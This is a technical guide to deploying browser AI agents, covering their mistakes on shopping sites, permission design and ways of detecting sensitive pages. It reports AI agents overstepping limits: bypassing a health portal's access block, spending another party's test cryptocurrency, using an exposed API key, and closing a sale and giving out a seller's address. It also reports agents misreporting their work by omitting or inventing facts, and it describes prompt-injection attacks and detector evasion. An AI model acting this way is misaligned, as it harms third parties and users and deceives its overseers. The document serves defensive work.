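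The two studies' results on social proof therefore differ sharply, since it nearly always worked on most of the *DECEPTICON* agents. The tasks probably explain part of the gap. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, the social pressure promotes a free trial unrelated to the user's task, so the agent can decline it and continue. But an agent looking for the "best" air fryer has some reason to consider what other buyers chose.

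In both studies, agents failed on preselected extras about half the time or more. This is the misreading to plan for when deploying an agent to shop. Setting the agent to remove every optional item might help, though neither study tested this.

The OpenAI agent in *SusBench* often stopped to ask for confirmation. To keep the test running, the researchers had another model answer for the user, and it approved every request for permission. The agent's results therefore apply to a user who approves everything, and a more careful user might have caught some of the errors.

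Even the newest of these models, GPT-5, is old by now. It came out in August 2025, so the percentages shouldn't be quoted as failure rates for current products. A buyer also can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem, given what happened with the larger Qwen models.

### Taking "handle this" as permission to commit

An agent can read every page correctly and still do more than the user wanted. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can browse websites and negotiate for a user, and it keeps working after the user leaves the app. In September 2026, the technology reviewer Matt Robb had it handle enquiries about a Logitech keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace.

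According to Mint, Robb's screenshots indicate that Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between 8pm and 10pm. Robb said he had approved neither the deal nor the pickup. The buyer came to the building at about 9:15pm. At 9:27pm, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer waited outside and eventually left. Muse later apologised to Robb and suggested changing its automated replies so they would not say he was there without checking.

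Robb later found that he had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission. In a second article, Mint reports that he had expected Muse to keep asking about each offer. Meta maintained that Muse had not breached its privacy controls, but said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

The price is uncertain. Mint says that Muse accepted $600, which is far more than this keyboard costs new, but also mentions an error in how the price was displayed. The rest of the story comes from Robb and his screenshots. Mint notes that these do not explain why Muse gave out the address or treated the pickup as approved, and that only a log or an explanation from Meta could settle this.

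If Robb's account is right, Muse accepted an offer for him, disclosed where he lived, fixed a time and told a stranger that he was at home. It did all four through chat messages, so a permission to send messages would cover each of them, even though a seller might be happy to delegate haggling but never want software to give out an address. Meta says Muse asks before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases, but a standing "Always" removes that pause even when a message commits the user to something.

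Robb chose the setting, so Meta can fairly say that its software followed his choice. But he apparently took the setting as permission for Muse to talk to buyers, and Muse acted as if it could also close the sale. Meta's offer to reword the prompt suggests that it accepts some of this criticism. The order of events also matters, because a seller can cancel a sale before the buyer arrives but can't take back an address the buyer already has.

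Meta's security measures would not have prevented any of this. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from other systems, and a component called Sentinel controls its internet access. These measures can limit where an agent connects, but Robb had sent this one to Marketplace.

Even simple requests can be ambiguous. "Sort out my train to York" could mean finding a ticket, reserving one or paying for it. "Find the cheapest train and stop before payment" is clearer, and it lets the developer use software outside the model to stop the agent at the payment step.

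### Working around a refusal

Agents are useful partly because they look for another way to finish a task when a page fails to load or a button doesn't respond. They should not do this when a site has refused them access, or when the task needs money or a password that nobody gave them. Two OpenAI models, neither of them a consumer browser product, got this wrong in June 2026 while OpenAI was training or testing them.

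On 18 June, an agent was looking for figures on public medicine spending in Australia. The statistics portal of Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme, blocked its access to some of the information. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the agent bypassed the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The technical details are not public.

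Officials said the portal holds aggregated statistics and no individual patient records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. OpenAI's review found no evidence of access to patient records. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

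Only the breach of the Medicare portal is confirmed, and press accounts differ on how far the incident spread beyond it. TechRadar lists three other Australian agencies as possibly affected, while BOL News reports that officials considered the contact with three other sites authorised access to public information.

The other model used someone else's test cryptocurrency. On 26 June, OpenAI asked a research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Putting code on Sepolia requires a fee in test tokens, which have no value outside the test network. According to OpenAI's report, as quoted in Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the company "supplied no funded wallet" and gave the model no permission to spend from an account it found by itself.

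*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes a model that needed tokens to pay a fee. The model first tried to get free tokens from developer services and failed. It then wrote a script that checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, which are sets of words that unlock a wallet much as a password does. One wallet held enough tokens, and the model used them to pay the fee.

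Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model's reasoning about whether it was ethical to use a publicly known key. The model decided that it could spend the tokens because they were "effectively abandoned" and had no value. The tokens were in fact worthless, but the model still had no permission to spend them. OpenAI concluded that a model might act on its own estimate of the harm when it should have the owner's consent.

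That conclusion applies to browsers too. The research model had to write a script and search hundreds of addresses before it found a wallet it could use. An agent in the user's everyday browser may already have access to saved cards, open sessions and password-reset links in the user's email. The June cases show that a model may use a credential simply because it works, though they don't show that a consumer agent would do so, since products have their own instructions and limits. The cautious assumption for a deployer is that the agent might use any credential it can reach, including those unrelated to the task.

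In a smaller case, Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that an OpenAI model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county found an exposed API key, a code that lets software use an online service, and used it without authorisation. The question was about public earnings figures, so nothing in it would have warned a user that answering it might involve someone else's credentials.

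These cases are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, OpenAI cautioned that the six reports it published on 16 September, which included the California case, described individual events and did not show how often its models behave this way. Agents also behave this way outside laboratories. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the AI testing and research organisation METR, includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes that most of these occurred during real use. It took 21 of the 24 from the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models.

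After the wallet incident, OpenAI blocked live internet access in similar tests and extended its monitoring to alert security staff if a model gets online without permission. Both measures work even when the model has reasoned that an action is justified. A consumer browser agent can't do its job without internet access, so its developer has to limit which accounts and credentials the agent can use instead.

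### Why the user may not find out

A user who hands over a task usually learns the outcome from the agent's closing message. The same model that made the mistake writes that message. If it missed a ticked insurance box at checkout, for example, the message is unlikely to mention the insurance.

Cuvin and colleagues describe a case in which a site added a donation to the basket and the agent neither removed it nor mentioned it in its reasoning. An agent can also complete the task and fall for a trap like this in the same attempt. In their tests, the largest Qwen model reached the user's goal in 38.6% of attempts and fell for the trap in 73.7%. Those rates add up to 112.3%, so it must have done both in at least 12.3% of attempts. In such a case, the user would get the right order but might not discover the extra charge until weeks later.

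In the wallet case, the model's final answer reported that the work was complete but omitted that the model had unlocked someone else's wallet to pay, although it had this information. Engadget writes that the agent hid the act. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* suggests a more innocent explanation, that the model had already reasoned that the spending was justified and so did not treat it as something to explain. The published extracts don't settle which explanation is right, but the answer would have misled anyone relying on it either way.

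Other models reported results that they didn't have. After the model in the California case failed to get the earnings figures with the exposed key, it invented some and presented them as data from the source the user had asked for. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes another case from the development of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model wrote notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Some of the notes were instructions to make up missing data. According to OpenAI, the model often followed such instructions.

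Even OpenAI, which had the logs, took a long time to find some of these events. It discovered the Medicare breach on 11 August, almost eight weeks after it happened, and notified the Australian government on 10 September. It found the wallet incident on 25 September, three months late, during an audit of old runs. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had rated two further incidents "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards. The affected site may not notice either. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

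A home user has no team to audit old runs, but can compare the agent's message with records that the agent did not write. An itemised order confirmation would list the insurance, and the Marketplace chat would contain Robb's address. These records help only when the mistake affects the user's own accounts. In the wallet case, the fee came out of a stranger's balance, so the user's statements would have shown nothing wrong.

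## Recognising account, payment and credential pages

Software can stop an agent at a payment form only if it recognises the form. If the detector misses a sensitive page, the agent carries on as it would on any other page. The detector can also raise a false alarm on an ordinary page, which interrupts the user or blocks the task for no reason.

A detector can check the site's name, the rest of the address, the page markup and a screenshot of the page. Running the checks in that order saves time, because looking up a name on a list is almost instant and asking a model to interpret a screenshot is slow. It also protects secrets, because the first three checks can run inside the browser before the agent takes a screenshot. Asking a remote model whether a page shows a password means sending it any password on the page.

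### A fixed list of sites

Chrome's agent must get the user's confirmation before it opens certain sites, such as those that handle banking transactions or personal medical information. According to Parker, the browser identifies these sites with a deterministic check against a list. The same address always gives the same result, so nothing written on a page can change it.

The source code of Chromium contains a similar check. Chromium's *site_policy.cc* (2025), from version 139, decides whether the agent may act in a tab. It may not use the list that Parker describes, since it refuses a page outright and has no step for asking the user. The code works through these steps:

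1. Accept a page served from the user's own computer.
2. Refuse a page that does not use HTTPS, or whose address is a bare number instead of a name.
3. Refuse every page if the user has turned off Safe Browsing, Google's service for spotting dangerous sites.
4. If an allowlist is in use, accept any site on it.
5. Refuse a site whose name resembles that of a better-known site.
6. Look the site up on the list of blocked sites.

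The allowlist is a risk for anyone copying this design, because the code doesn't check allowlisted sites against the blocked list. One version of the allowlist also covers subdomains. If a company added its main domain to that version so that the agent could read the staff handbook, the agent would also be allowed into a payroll system on a subdomain. The code has a separate allowlist for exact names, which avoids this.

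The resemblance check catches imitation sites, which a list of real banks would not include. Chromium's *"Lookalike" Warnings in Google Chrome* explains that the browser compares an address with very popular sites and with sites the user has visited before. The agent's code blocks it from acting even where Chrome would show a person only a mild warning. Some false alarms are expected and accepted, according to a comment in the code.

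Automated tests from Chromium (2025) require a browser with bar.com on its blocked list to refuse sub.bar.com as well, but to allow c.com, which is on no list, so an unknown site passes. If the service that holds the list is unavailable, version 139 refuses every remaining page, with the comment "Fail closed". But a test named "FailOpen" requires the browser to allow bar.com when the service is running and no list has loaded. A deployer can check whether a product blocks or allows pages without a list by removing the list and sending the agent to a site that was on it.

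Anthropic also sorts sites into categories. According to its *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude cannot open some sites, such as adult sites and known piracy sites, and asks before it opens financial sites. Anthropic thinks it has probably not captured every site in these categories and asks users to report omissions. Its advice to users covers more than the published categories, as it also warns against using the extension for medical information, legal documents and work accounts with sensitive data. The warning about medical information doesn't mean that the software will recognise a hospital portal.

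Longer lists help only up to a point. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement that found login pages on 358,900 domains in Google's list of the top million sites. A list of every site with a login page would cover more than a third of those million, and an agent that had to stop at each one would be little use. Lists work best for sites where nearly every page is sensitive, such as banks, password managers and webmail. They work badly for shops and rail companies, where harmless pages far outnumber risky ones.

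Kim and colleagues make a related distinction between agents that can reach a predefined set of sensitive data and agents that can reach arbitrary sensitive data. A company that gives its agent access to three internal systems can list every sensitive page in them. Nobody can list in advance every sensitive page that an agent might reach in a person's everyday browser.

### Address patterns

Many sites use predictable words in their addresses, so a detector can flag any address that includes a word such as "login", "checkout", "billing" or "reset". This works even on sites too small to be on any list. It can also distinguish the rail company's timetable from its payment form on the same host, as long as their paths differ.

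*State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (Bhardwaj and Sastry, 2026) reports a 94.2% true positive rate for finding login pages through URL paths such as /login. The study used a crawler, a program that visits sites automatically, to count how many of the 100,000 most popular sites support passkeys, which replace passwords. The crawler was looking for login pages, so the result doesn't show how well URL paths would identify payment or account pages, or how often they would flag ordinary pages during everyday browsing.

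Patterns miss addresses in other languages and addresses made of meaningless codes, and they also flag harmless pages, such as a help article filed under /login/problems. A site can remove the need to guess by publishing a file that gives the exact addresses where users create and manage passkeys. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, published a draft of this scheme in August 2025, but Bhardwaj and Sastry found the file on only 12 of the 100,000 sites.

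The detector has to check the final address the browser reaches, because a link may redirect, as the link in LayerX's puzzle attack did. Chromium applies its safety policy to each navigation in a tab that the agent controls, so it can intercept a click that leads to a blocked site. When it checks a tab, it also uses the address of the loaded page.

### Signals in the page markup

Sites often label password and card number fields in their markup so that browsers and password managers can fill them in, and a detector can read the same labels. *Form control infrastructure*, part of WHATWG's HTML standard, defines these labels as values of the `autocomplete` attribute. The table lists the most useful ones, along with the older password field type.

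| Signal | What the field is for | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| `type="password"` | Text that the browser masks as the user types | Sign-in and password forms |
| `current-password` | The account's existing password | Sign-in, or confirming a change to an account |
| `new-password` | A password the user is choosing | Sign-up, reset or password change |
| `one-time-code` | A code that verifies identity | The second step of a sign-in |
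| `webauthn` | A field where the browser may offer a passkey | Sign-in |
| `cc-number`, `cc-exp`, `cc-csc` | Card number, expiry date and security code | Checkout, or saving a card |
| `transaction-amount` | The sum the user wants to pay or bid | Checkout or auction |

A rule that looks only for `type="password"` will miss some password fields. The standard also allows the `autocomplete` values `current-password`, `new-password` and `one-time-code` on plain text fields, and a site has a good reason to use a plain field for a one-time code, since the user needs to see the digits. The detector also has to split the `autocomplete` value into words and ignore case when comparing them. A field can carry a value such as `billing cc-number` or `current-password webauthn`, and a rule that expects exactly `cc-number` would miss `billing cc-number`.

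The value `off` is harder to interpret. In the standard, it can mean that the data is particularly sensitive, that the user will never enter the same value twice, or that the site suggests entries itself. A field for a bank's one-time key and a search box with its own suggestions could therefore both have it. A detector should give `off` some weight when a page has other suspicious features, but flagging every field with that value would also flag many search boxes.

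Many fields have no useful `autocomplete` value. MDN's *autocomplete HTML attribute* explains that the value `on` lets the browser fill in a field but doesn't specify the type of data, so the browser has to infer it. W3C's *Technique H98* notes that some password managers use rules of thumb to guess what a field is for, and that the attribute makes those guesses accurate. A detector can use similar rules. For example, a short numeric field labelled "CVV" next to one labelled "Expiry" is almost certainly part of a card form, whatever its `autocomplete` value.

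Account pages are the hardest to recognise this way. The standard has values for a street address, a birthday and a telephone number, but these also appear on newsletter and delivery forms. Other account pages only display information. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of how agents leak private data, used simple test pages that included lists of account settings for 56 tasks and tables, such as bank statements and sign-in logs, for another 35. A bank statement can consist entirely of text in a table, so a rule that searches for sensitive input fields would find nothing, even though the page may show everything the user bought that month.

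### Payment frames and browser functions

Many shops embed a payment company's card form in a frame, so that the card number goes to that company and never reaches the shop's server. The card fields are then in a separate document, and the shop's own markup contains a frame element with the payment company's address. A detector can keep a list of payment companies' hosts and flag any page with a visible frame from one of them. It should ignore invisible frames, because some payment scripts load them on ordinary shop pages to detect fraud.

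A page can also have the browser itself handle a sign-in or payment. It calls `navigator.credentials.get()` to sign a user in with a passkey and `navigator.credentials.create()` to register a new one. For payments, it can create a `PaymentRequest` object and call its `show()` method, which opens the browser's own payment window. Software that controls the browser can watch for these calls. They are strong evidence of what the page is for, because a page has little reason to open a payment window except to take a payment.

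The call that registers a passkey deserves particular attention because whoever holds the new passkey can use it to sign in later. An agent tricked into registering one could give an attacker lasting access to the account.

Bhardwaj and Sastry's crawler combined 43 rules based on button text, markup, function calls, network requests and the names of known code libraries. The researchers refined the rules by examining more than 1,500 sites by hand, until further sites rarely revealed anything new. But a crawler that only loads a page can still miss a passkey option. Google's sign-in page calls the passkey function as it loads but shows the option only when the user clicks in the email field. Intuit's page shows the option after the user submits an email address, and other sites don't call the function until the user presses a button.

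An agent's detector has an advantage here because the agent clicks through steps that a crawler skips. If the detector runs throughout the task, it can catch the call when it happens. It needs to hold the call until it has decided what to do, because recording the call afterwards would be too late to prevent a payment.

### A model that judges the rendered page

A model can recognise a bank statement from its appearance, even if the address is meaningless and the markup has no labels, and can read a button that says "Confirm transfer" in Portuguese. Chrome uses model-based checks alongside its list of sites. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before it completes a purchase or sends a message, and that Google is still improving its classifiers' accuracy on edge cases and grey areas. This is a weaker promise than the one about listed sites, where the agent always asks.

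Several published tools use models to judge something close to page sensitivity, but not page sensitivity itself. *PrivWeb* (2025) detects private elements within a page and hides them from the agent. It works from a predefined set of private information and can flag harmless elements by mistake. Users can mark any detected element as sensitive, but nobody in its user study did, so a deployer can't count on users to fill in what the detector misses.

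*When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) uses a model to rate the text that an agent is about to type as non-sensitive, personal or highly sensitive. It uses a separate prompt to infer from an element's markup and nearby text whether the element will, for example, authorise, delete or submit something. Rating the text can catch a password before the agent types it into a form that looks harmless. But the rating must rely only on the literal text, and a six-digit one-time code looks the same as an order number. An agent that clicks "Pay" with a saved card types nothing, so only the prompt that examines the button could help.

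Deployers should not use a filter for injected instructions as a substitute for a page detector. *WebSentinel* (2026) instructs its model to treat a standard payment form on a checkout page as normal unless the wording is misleading or coercive. This is correct for a tool that looks for attacks, but it means a genuine bank transfer page should pass the filter, and the agent could still send money to the wrong person there.

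An attacker might put text on the page to mislead the model into treating a payment form as only a demonstration. The detector can limit this risk by using the model's answer only to add flags, never to remove those raised by the list or the markup.

### Hard cases

Some shops open the checkout as a panel over the product page without changing the address, so neither an address check nor an inspection of the markup at page load would detect it. A detector has to inspect the markup again whenever the page changes and immediately before each action. Bhardwaj and Sastry found that many modern sites build their login forms only after the page has loaded and run hundreds of kilobytes of code. Inspecting only the HTML that first arrives from the server would miss those forms.

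When a payment form is in a frame from another origin, the same-origin policy prevents scripts in the shop's page from reading it. The browser can read it, and so can an extension with permission to run in every frame, so the detector should run in the browser or in such an extension. Chrome's design hides frames from the agent's model if their origins are unrelated to the task. This reduces the risk of leaks, but a model that judged the page from this filtered view might miss card fields that the user can see.

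For email, it is safer to put webmail sites on the list and treat the whole inbox as a credential page than to check each message. A message with a reset code has no password field, and its web address looks like that of any other message. A detector could search for a short number near words such as "verification code", or for a password reset link, but many senders put the code in the subject line, where the agent may read it before opening the message. Treating the whole inbox as a credential page produces many false alarms if the user mainly wants the agent to sort newsletters, and there is no good way to avoid them while reset codes arrive in the same inbox.

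Keys in a code repository also sit among ordinary text. A file with an access key has the same host, layout and type of address as a file without one. Some services issue keys with a fixed prefix, such as "ghp_" for one type of GitHub token, and a detector can search for these prefixes before the text reaches the model. But usernames and passwords like those LayerX's agents copied have no fixed format. Kim and colleagues list access to private repositories among the known results of prompt injection, which is a good reason to flag every page of a private repository and rely on pattern matching only for public ones.

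Finally, a hostile page can omit the markup that would identify a password field. Its author can ask for a password in a plain text field labelled "Member phrase", with no `autocomplete` value, on a domain registered that morning. In the attack that Guo and colleagues describe, the attacker controls both the page that asks the agent to sign in and the form that receives the data. A detector cannot rely on site lists, words in the address or markup to recognise such a page, so it has only the text that the agent is about to type and the model's judgement of the page.

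### A combined rule

The checks fit into one short rule. Its default answer is "sensitive", and a page counts as ordinary only if it passes every test.

```
function classify(page):
    if the site list is missing or out of date:
        return SENSITIVE
    if the host, or a domain above it, is on the list:
        return SENSITIVE
    if the address matches a sensitive pattern:
        return SENSITIVE

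    for each document in the page, including frames:
        if it is visible and cannot be inspected:
            return SENSITIVE
        if it has a password, code or card field:
            return SENSITIVE
        if it comes from a known payment host and is visible:
            return SENSITIVE
        if it calls a passkey or payment function:
            return SENSITIVE
        if its text contains a code or key in a known format:
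            return SENSITIVE

    answer = model's judgement of the rendered page
    if answer is "ordinary" and confidence is high:
        return ORDINARY
    return SENSITIVE
```

The browser should run this rule after every change to the page and before every action, and it should not reuse an old answer just because the address is the same. If the model is slow or its server fails, the last line still flags the page. The system's response to a flagged page, such as blocking it or asking the user, is a separate choice.

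A detector that treats uncertainty as sensitive and can't inspect frames from other origins would flag a large part of the web, because advertisements often arrive in frames. If this produces too many flags, the developer should give the detector access to the frames rather than remove the rule that flags them. Without that rule, the detector would miss every card form in a frame from a payment company that isn't on its list.

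The confidence threshold also needs testing, because a model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. The developer can have people label a sample of pages, then raise the threshold until the model misses few enough sensitive pages.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the errors add up. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 page visits, 400 to sensitive pages and 9,600 to ordinary ones. The system uses only a site list and markup rules, and the rules examine only the pages the list did not flag.

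| Check | Sensitive pages flagged | False alarms | Sensitive pages still unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site list | 280 | 10 | 120 |
| Markup rules | 96 | 192 | 24 |
| Both together | 376 | 202 | 24 |

The system misses 24 of the 400 sensitive pages, or 6%. It raises 578 flags, of which 376 (about 65%) are correct and 202 are false.

The checks behind this total differ widely in accuracy. Nearly 97% of the list's flags are correct, compared with one in three of the flags from the markup rules. The markup rules flag only 2% of the ordinary pages they examine, but they examine 9,590 ordinary pages and only 120 sensitive ones, so most of their flags are false alarms.

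Adding a model would reduce the misses further, but with more false alarms for each sensitive page caught. Suppose the model examines the remaining 9,422 pages, finds 18 of the 24 missed ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which is 94 pages. The misses fall to 6, or 1.5% of sensitive pages, but only 57% of all flags are now correct. The model raises about five false alarms for each extra sensitive page it finds. That is worthwhile if the missed pages are bank transfers but not if they are forum profile pages, so a developer should look at which pages the system misses as well as how many.

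### Published accuracy

There appears to be no published miss rate or false alarm rate for any browser agent's detector of sensitive pages. Google and Anthropic describe their lists without giving either figure. The nearest results come from tools built for other purposes.

The most relevant work is on a login page detector for ordinary browsers. Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2025) tested it on 103 pages in *A Login Page Transparency and Visual Similarity-Based Zero-Day Phishing Defense Protocol*. It found all 67 login pages and wrongly flagged two other pages, so 97.1% of its flags were correct.

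This figure would not apply to an agent's browsing, even if the detector worked equally well there. About two-thirds of the test pages were login pages, while only 4% of the pages in the invented example were sensitive. The detector raised two false alarms on 36 ordinary pages, a rate of 5.6%. At that rate, 9,600 ordinary visits would produce about 533 false alarms, and only 43% of the flags would be correct even if the detector found all 400 sensitive pages.

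The sample is also small, so even with no misses in 67 attempts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 4%. The detector looks only for login pages, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a checkout, a bank statement or an inbox.

### When an attacker designs the page

The rates in the example are averages over pages whose owners want their forms to work. A shop labels its card fields because customers like autofill, but a phisher gains nothing from a label that alerts a detector. If a fake sign-in page avoids every signal, the system will miss it on every visit, so the 6% average does not describe the risk of losing a password there.

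Attackers can also use the same browser as the victim, along with any public source code, to test and revise their page until nothing flags it. Varshney and colleagues similarly note that attackers can easily bypass older phishing detectors based on page features once they understand how the detectors work.

One proposed defence would have site owners register their login pages in a public log. The browser would look for proof of registration whenever it recognised a login page, but would load any other page without this check. A phisher would therefore only need to fool the login page detector to avoid the rest of the defence, and a test on 103 pages can't show how hard that would be for someone deliberately trying to do it.

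An attacker can also cause false alarms on purpose. A page could contain dozens of harmless panels with password fields, so that the user gets used to dismissing warnings before the real request arrives.

The figures are more reliable when the attacker hijacks an agent and sends it to a genuine sensitive page. In the attacks on Comet, the agent opened the user's real Gmail and 1Password accounts. The attacker could not change either site's name or markup, so a list containing both names would have flagged both. But the attacker still chooses the destination, so if the detector misses 24 genuine pages in 10,000 visits, an attacker who knows which pages those are can send the agent to them every time.

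A system is more likely to detect a fake page if it also checks information that the attacker doesn't control. The attacker writes the labels on the page's text fields, but the user's password manager stores a separate record of which site each password belongs to. If the agent is about to type the user's bank password into any other site, the system can use that record to flag the action, whatever the page looks like.

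## Keeping the agent off sensitive pages

A detector only labels a page as sensitive. The developer, an administrator or the user has to decide what the agent may do there. The software can block the page, ask the user before opening it, let the agent read it without clicking or typing, or treat it like any other page.

### Block, ask, read only or allow

Blocking a page still works when the user isn't watching or when an attacker already controls the agent. It is also the most restrictive safeguard, because the agent can do nothing useful on the page. The user can usually still open the page themselves. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls*, if a user types a blocked address into the browser built into Claude's desktop app, the page loads under a warning banner and Claude's tools stop working on it.

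Asking the user before the agent opens a sensitive site keeps the site available, but the user has to judge whether the visit makes sense. This is easy when the site is unrelated to the task, such as WhatsApp during a newsletter sign-up. It is much harder when the site fits the task, as Google Drive did in the plan that preceded Zenity's theft of the user's files. Roesner and Kohlbrenner also cite earlier research in which people missed warnings and grew tired of frequent prompts.

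OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace* describes settings that limit an approval to one turn (the agent's work on a single message) or to one conversation. Administrators can also prevent employees from saving "Always allow" for a site, which would let the agent use that site from then on without asking.

Read-only access stops an agent from buying things, transferring money or changing settings, so it suits bank statements and order histories. It doesn't prevent leaks, because an agent that has read a bank balance can type it into another site. It also doesn't protect a credential page, where an attacker may only need the agent to read a code. Some links take effect as soon as the browser opens them, such as a link that confirms a new email address, so a read-only rule has to restrict which links the agent may follow. Read-only access isn't always available.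 OpenAI's enterprise settings have separate permissions for site access, uploads, downloads and low-level debugging, but none for reading without clicking.

Allowing a site makes sense when the agent has work to do there, and it need not remove every check. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent in ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, still asks before making a payment or booking on an allowed site.

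### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist lets the agent open any site that isn't listed, including a bank that the list's maintainer forgot. An allowlist blocks unlisted sites by default, so forgetting one inconveniences the user rather than putting their money at risk. Allowlists suit jobs that use the same few sites every month, but work poorly for comparing prices across shops the user has never heard of.

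Vendors tend to favour allowlists for companies. According to Microsoft's *Configure browsing with Copilot*, the agent in Edge isn't available until an administrator adds a site to the allowlist. Administrators can also enter an asterisk to allow every site, then rely on the blocklist. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist and expanding it over time. It keeps its extension off by default for organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Even after an owner turns on the extension, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows some or changes the default.

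In the personal settings of OpenAI's Chrome extension, the "allowlist" is the list of domains that the agent can use without asking again. Adding a site to it doesn't confine the agent to that site.

Products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Suppose an administrator blocks all of example.com but allows invoices.example.com. In OpenAI's enterprise settings, a block overrides any other matching rule, so the invoice site stays blocked. Microsoft says Edge applies the most specific matching rule, so the invoice site should open. An administrator who copies rules from one product to another therefore needs to test them again.

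Neither company's site rules can allow one page and block another on the same origin. OpenAI's rules apply to an entire origin, and Edge ignores any path in the address. The rail company's timetable and payment form share a host, so a site rule must allow the agent on both or block it from both. To allow the timetable but block the payment form, the deployer needs a page detector.

### Removing the session

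A list of sensitive sites protects only the accounts that someone thought to include. Running the agent in a browser profile with no signed-in accounts protects the others too, because an injected instruction to visit the user's bank then leads only to the bank's sign-in page. Anthropic recommends using a separate profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a logged-out mode to help keep the agent off sensitive pages. In this mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and needed specific approval before signing in to any account. Atlas is no longer available, but ChatGPT's desktop browser and cloud browser each keep their own sessions. The cloud browser also has no access to the open tabs, history, saved passwords or extensions in the user's personal browser.

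This separation can weaken over time. When a user signs in to a site in the cloud browser, the session remains for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it. After a few months, the agent's browser may be signed in to nearly as many accounts as the user's own. The desktop app can also import cookies and passwords from another browser, which would undo the separation in one step, though OpenAI lets enterprise administrators turn the import off. Using a password manager or webmail in the new profile brings back the same risk.

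Clearing the cookies after each job removes saved logins from the profile, but the user has to sign in again next time. Some websites also block automated visitors, so they may not work in the cloud browser even though they work in the user's own browser.

For most deployments, a separate profile should still be the first safeguard, because it protects the user's other accounts even when the list is incomplete and the detector is wrong. An allowlist can then limit where the agent can send what it reads in the few accounts it can access.

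### Why the model can't enforce the rule

The browser can check each address against a list without involving the model. A developer could instead instruct the model never to open a bank's website, but the model would read that instruction together with the text of hostile pages, and an attacker's text might override it, as happened with the confirmation rule in Atlas.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between what an agent cannot do and what it will not do. In Firefox, the agent receives only a prompt that the browser builds from the text of the outer page. The content of an embedded frame never reaches the model, so nothing an attacker writes can make the agent read it. In the researchers' early trials, ChatGPT in Atlas with agent mode off sometimes included text from frames, but in later trials it consistently left that text out. They suspect that this restriction came from the model's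 training rather than the browser's design. A restriction that comes from training can fail under a better-written attack.

A company can also enforce its list on the network, using a proxy or firewall. This covers every program on the machine, including an agent that bypasses the browser's own check. But web traffic is usually encrypted, so the filter can identify the host but not the page. The filter will also block an employee who shares a browser with the agent, so network rules work best when the agent has its own machine.

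The browser should sometimes be stricter with the agent than with a person. Edge uses Microsoft's SmartScreen service to detect scam and malware sites, and Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025) states that the agent cannot bypass SmartScreen's block page.

### Redirects, frames, tabs and composed addresses

Like the detector, the site rule has to apply to the address a redirect leads to, as well as the one in the link. A page can also send the browser to another site on its own after loading. Parker writes that Chrome vets navigations the same way whether the page or the agent starts them.

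An allowed page can display a blocked site in an embedded frame without the tab navigating to it, so the software has to filter what it sends to the model as well as restrict where the browser goes. If the agent takes screenshots, the filter has to cover the frame in the image as well as remove its text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Claude in Chrome read the visible part of a frame from another origin but not the part out of view, which suggests that it was reading an image.

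The same rules should apply to every tab the agent can read, including tabs opened by a click and tabs the user had open before the task. Otherwise, the agent could read a bank statement in a tab it never opened.

URLs that the agent writes itself are risky because they can contain stolen data. An attacker might ask the agent to open a link to the attacker's server with the user's home address added to the end. Chrome restricts URLs that the model generates to known, public ones, which would exclude a URL built from private data.

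Attackers can bypass site restrictions by exploiting errors in how software reads an address, and this has happened in an open-source agent framework. The name of an allowed site can appear in parts of an address other than the host, so the safest approach is to check the host the browser will contact against the list of allowed sites.

Finally, an agent that can run its own code may not need to navigate at all. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Claude in Chrome could run JavaScript both in the main page and in frames from other origins. They caution users against Claude in Chrome particularly for this reason. OpenAI's enterprise settings let administrators turn off full access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which gives software low-level control of the browser. An agent that only fills in forms and downloads files shouldn't need that access.

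### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Chrome's design, called Agent Origin Sets, gives each task its own short list of origins. Parker describes two sets. The agent can read content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it can also click and type. The full design works like this:

1. The user gives the agent a task, and the main model, or planner, proposes the origins it needs.
2. A separate gating function decides whether each origin is relevant to the task and which set it belongs in. This function sees no untrusted web content, so a hostile page cannot address it directly.
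3. The browser sends the planner content only from origins in the two sets, or from pages that the user has chosen to share. It leaves out frames from any other origin.
4. The agent can click and type only on the read-writable origins.
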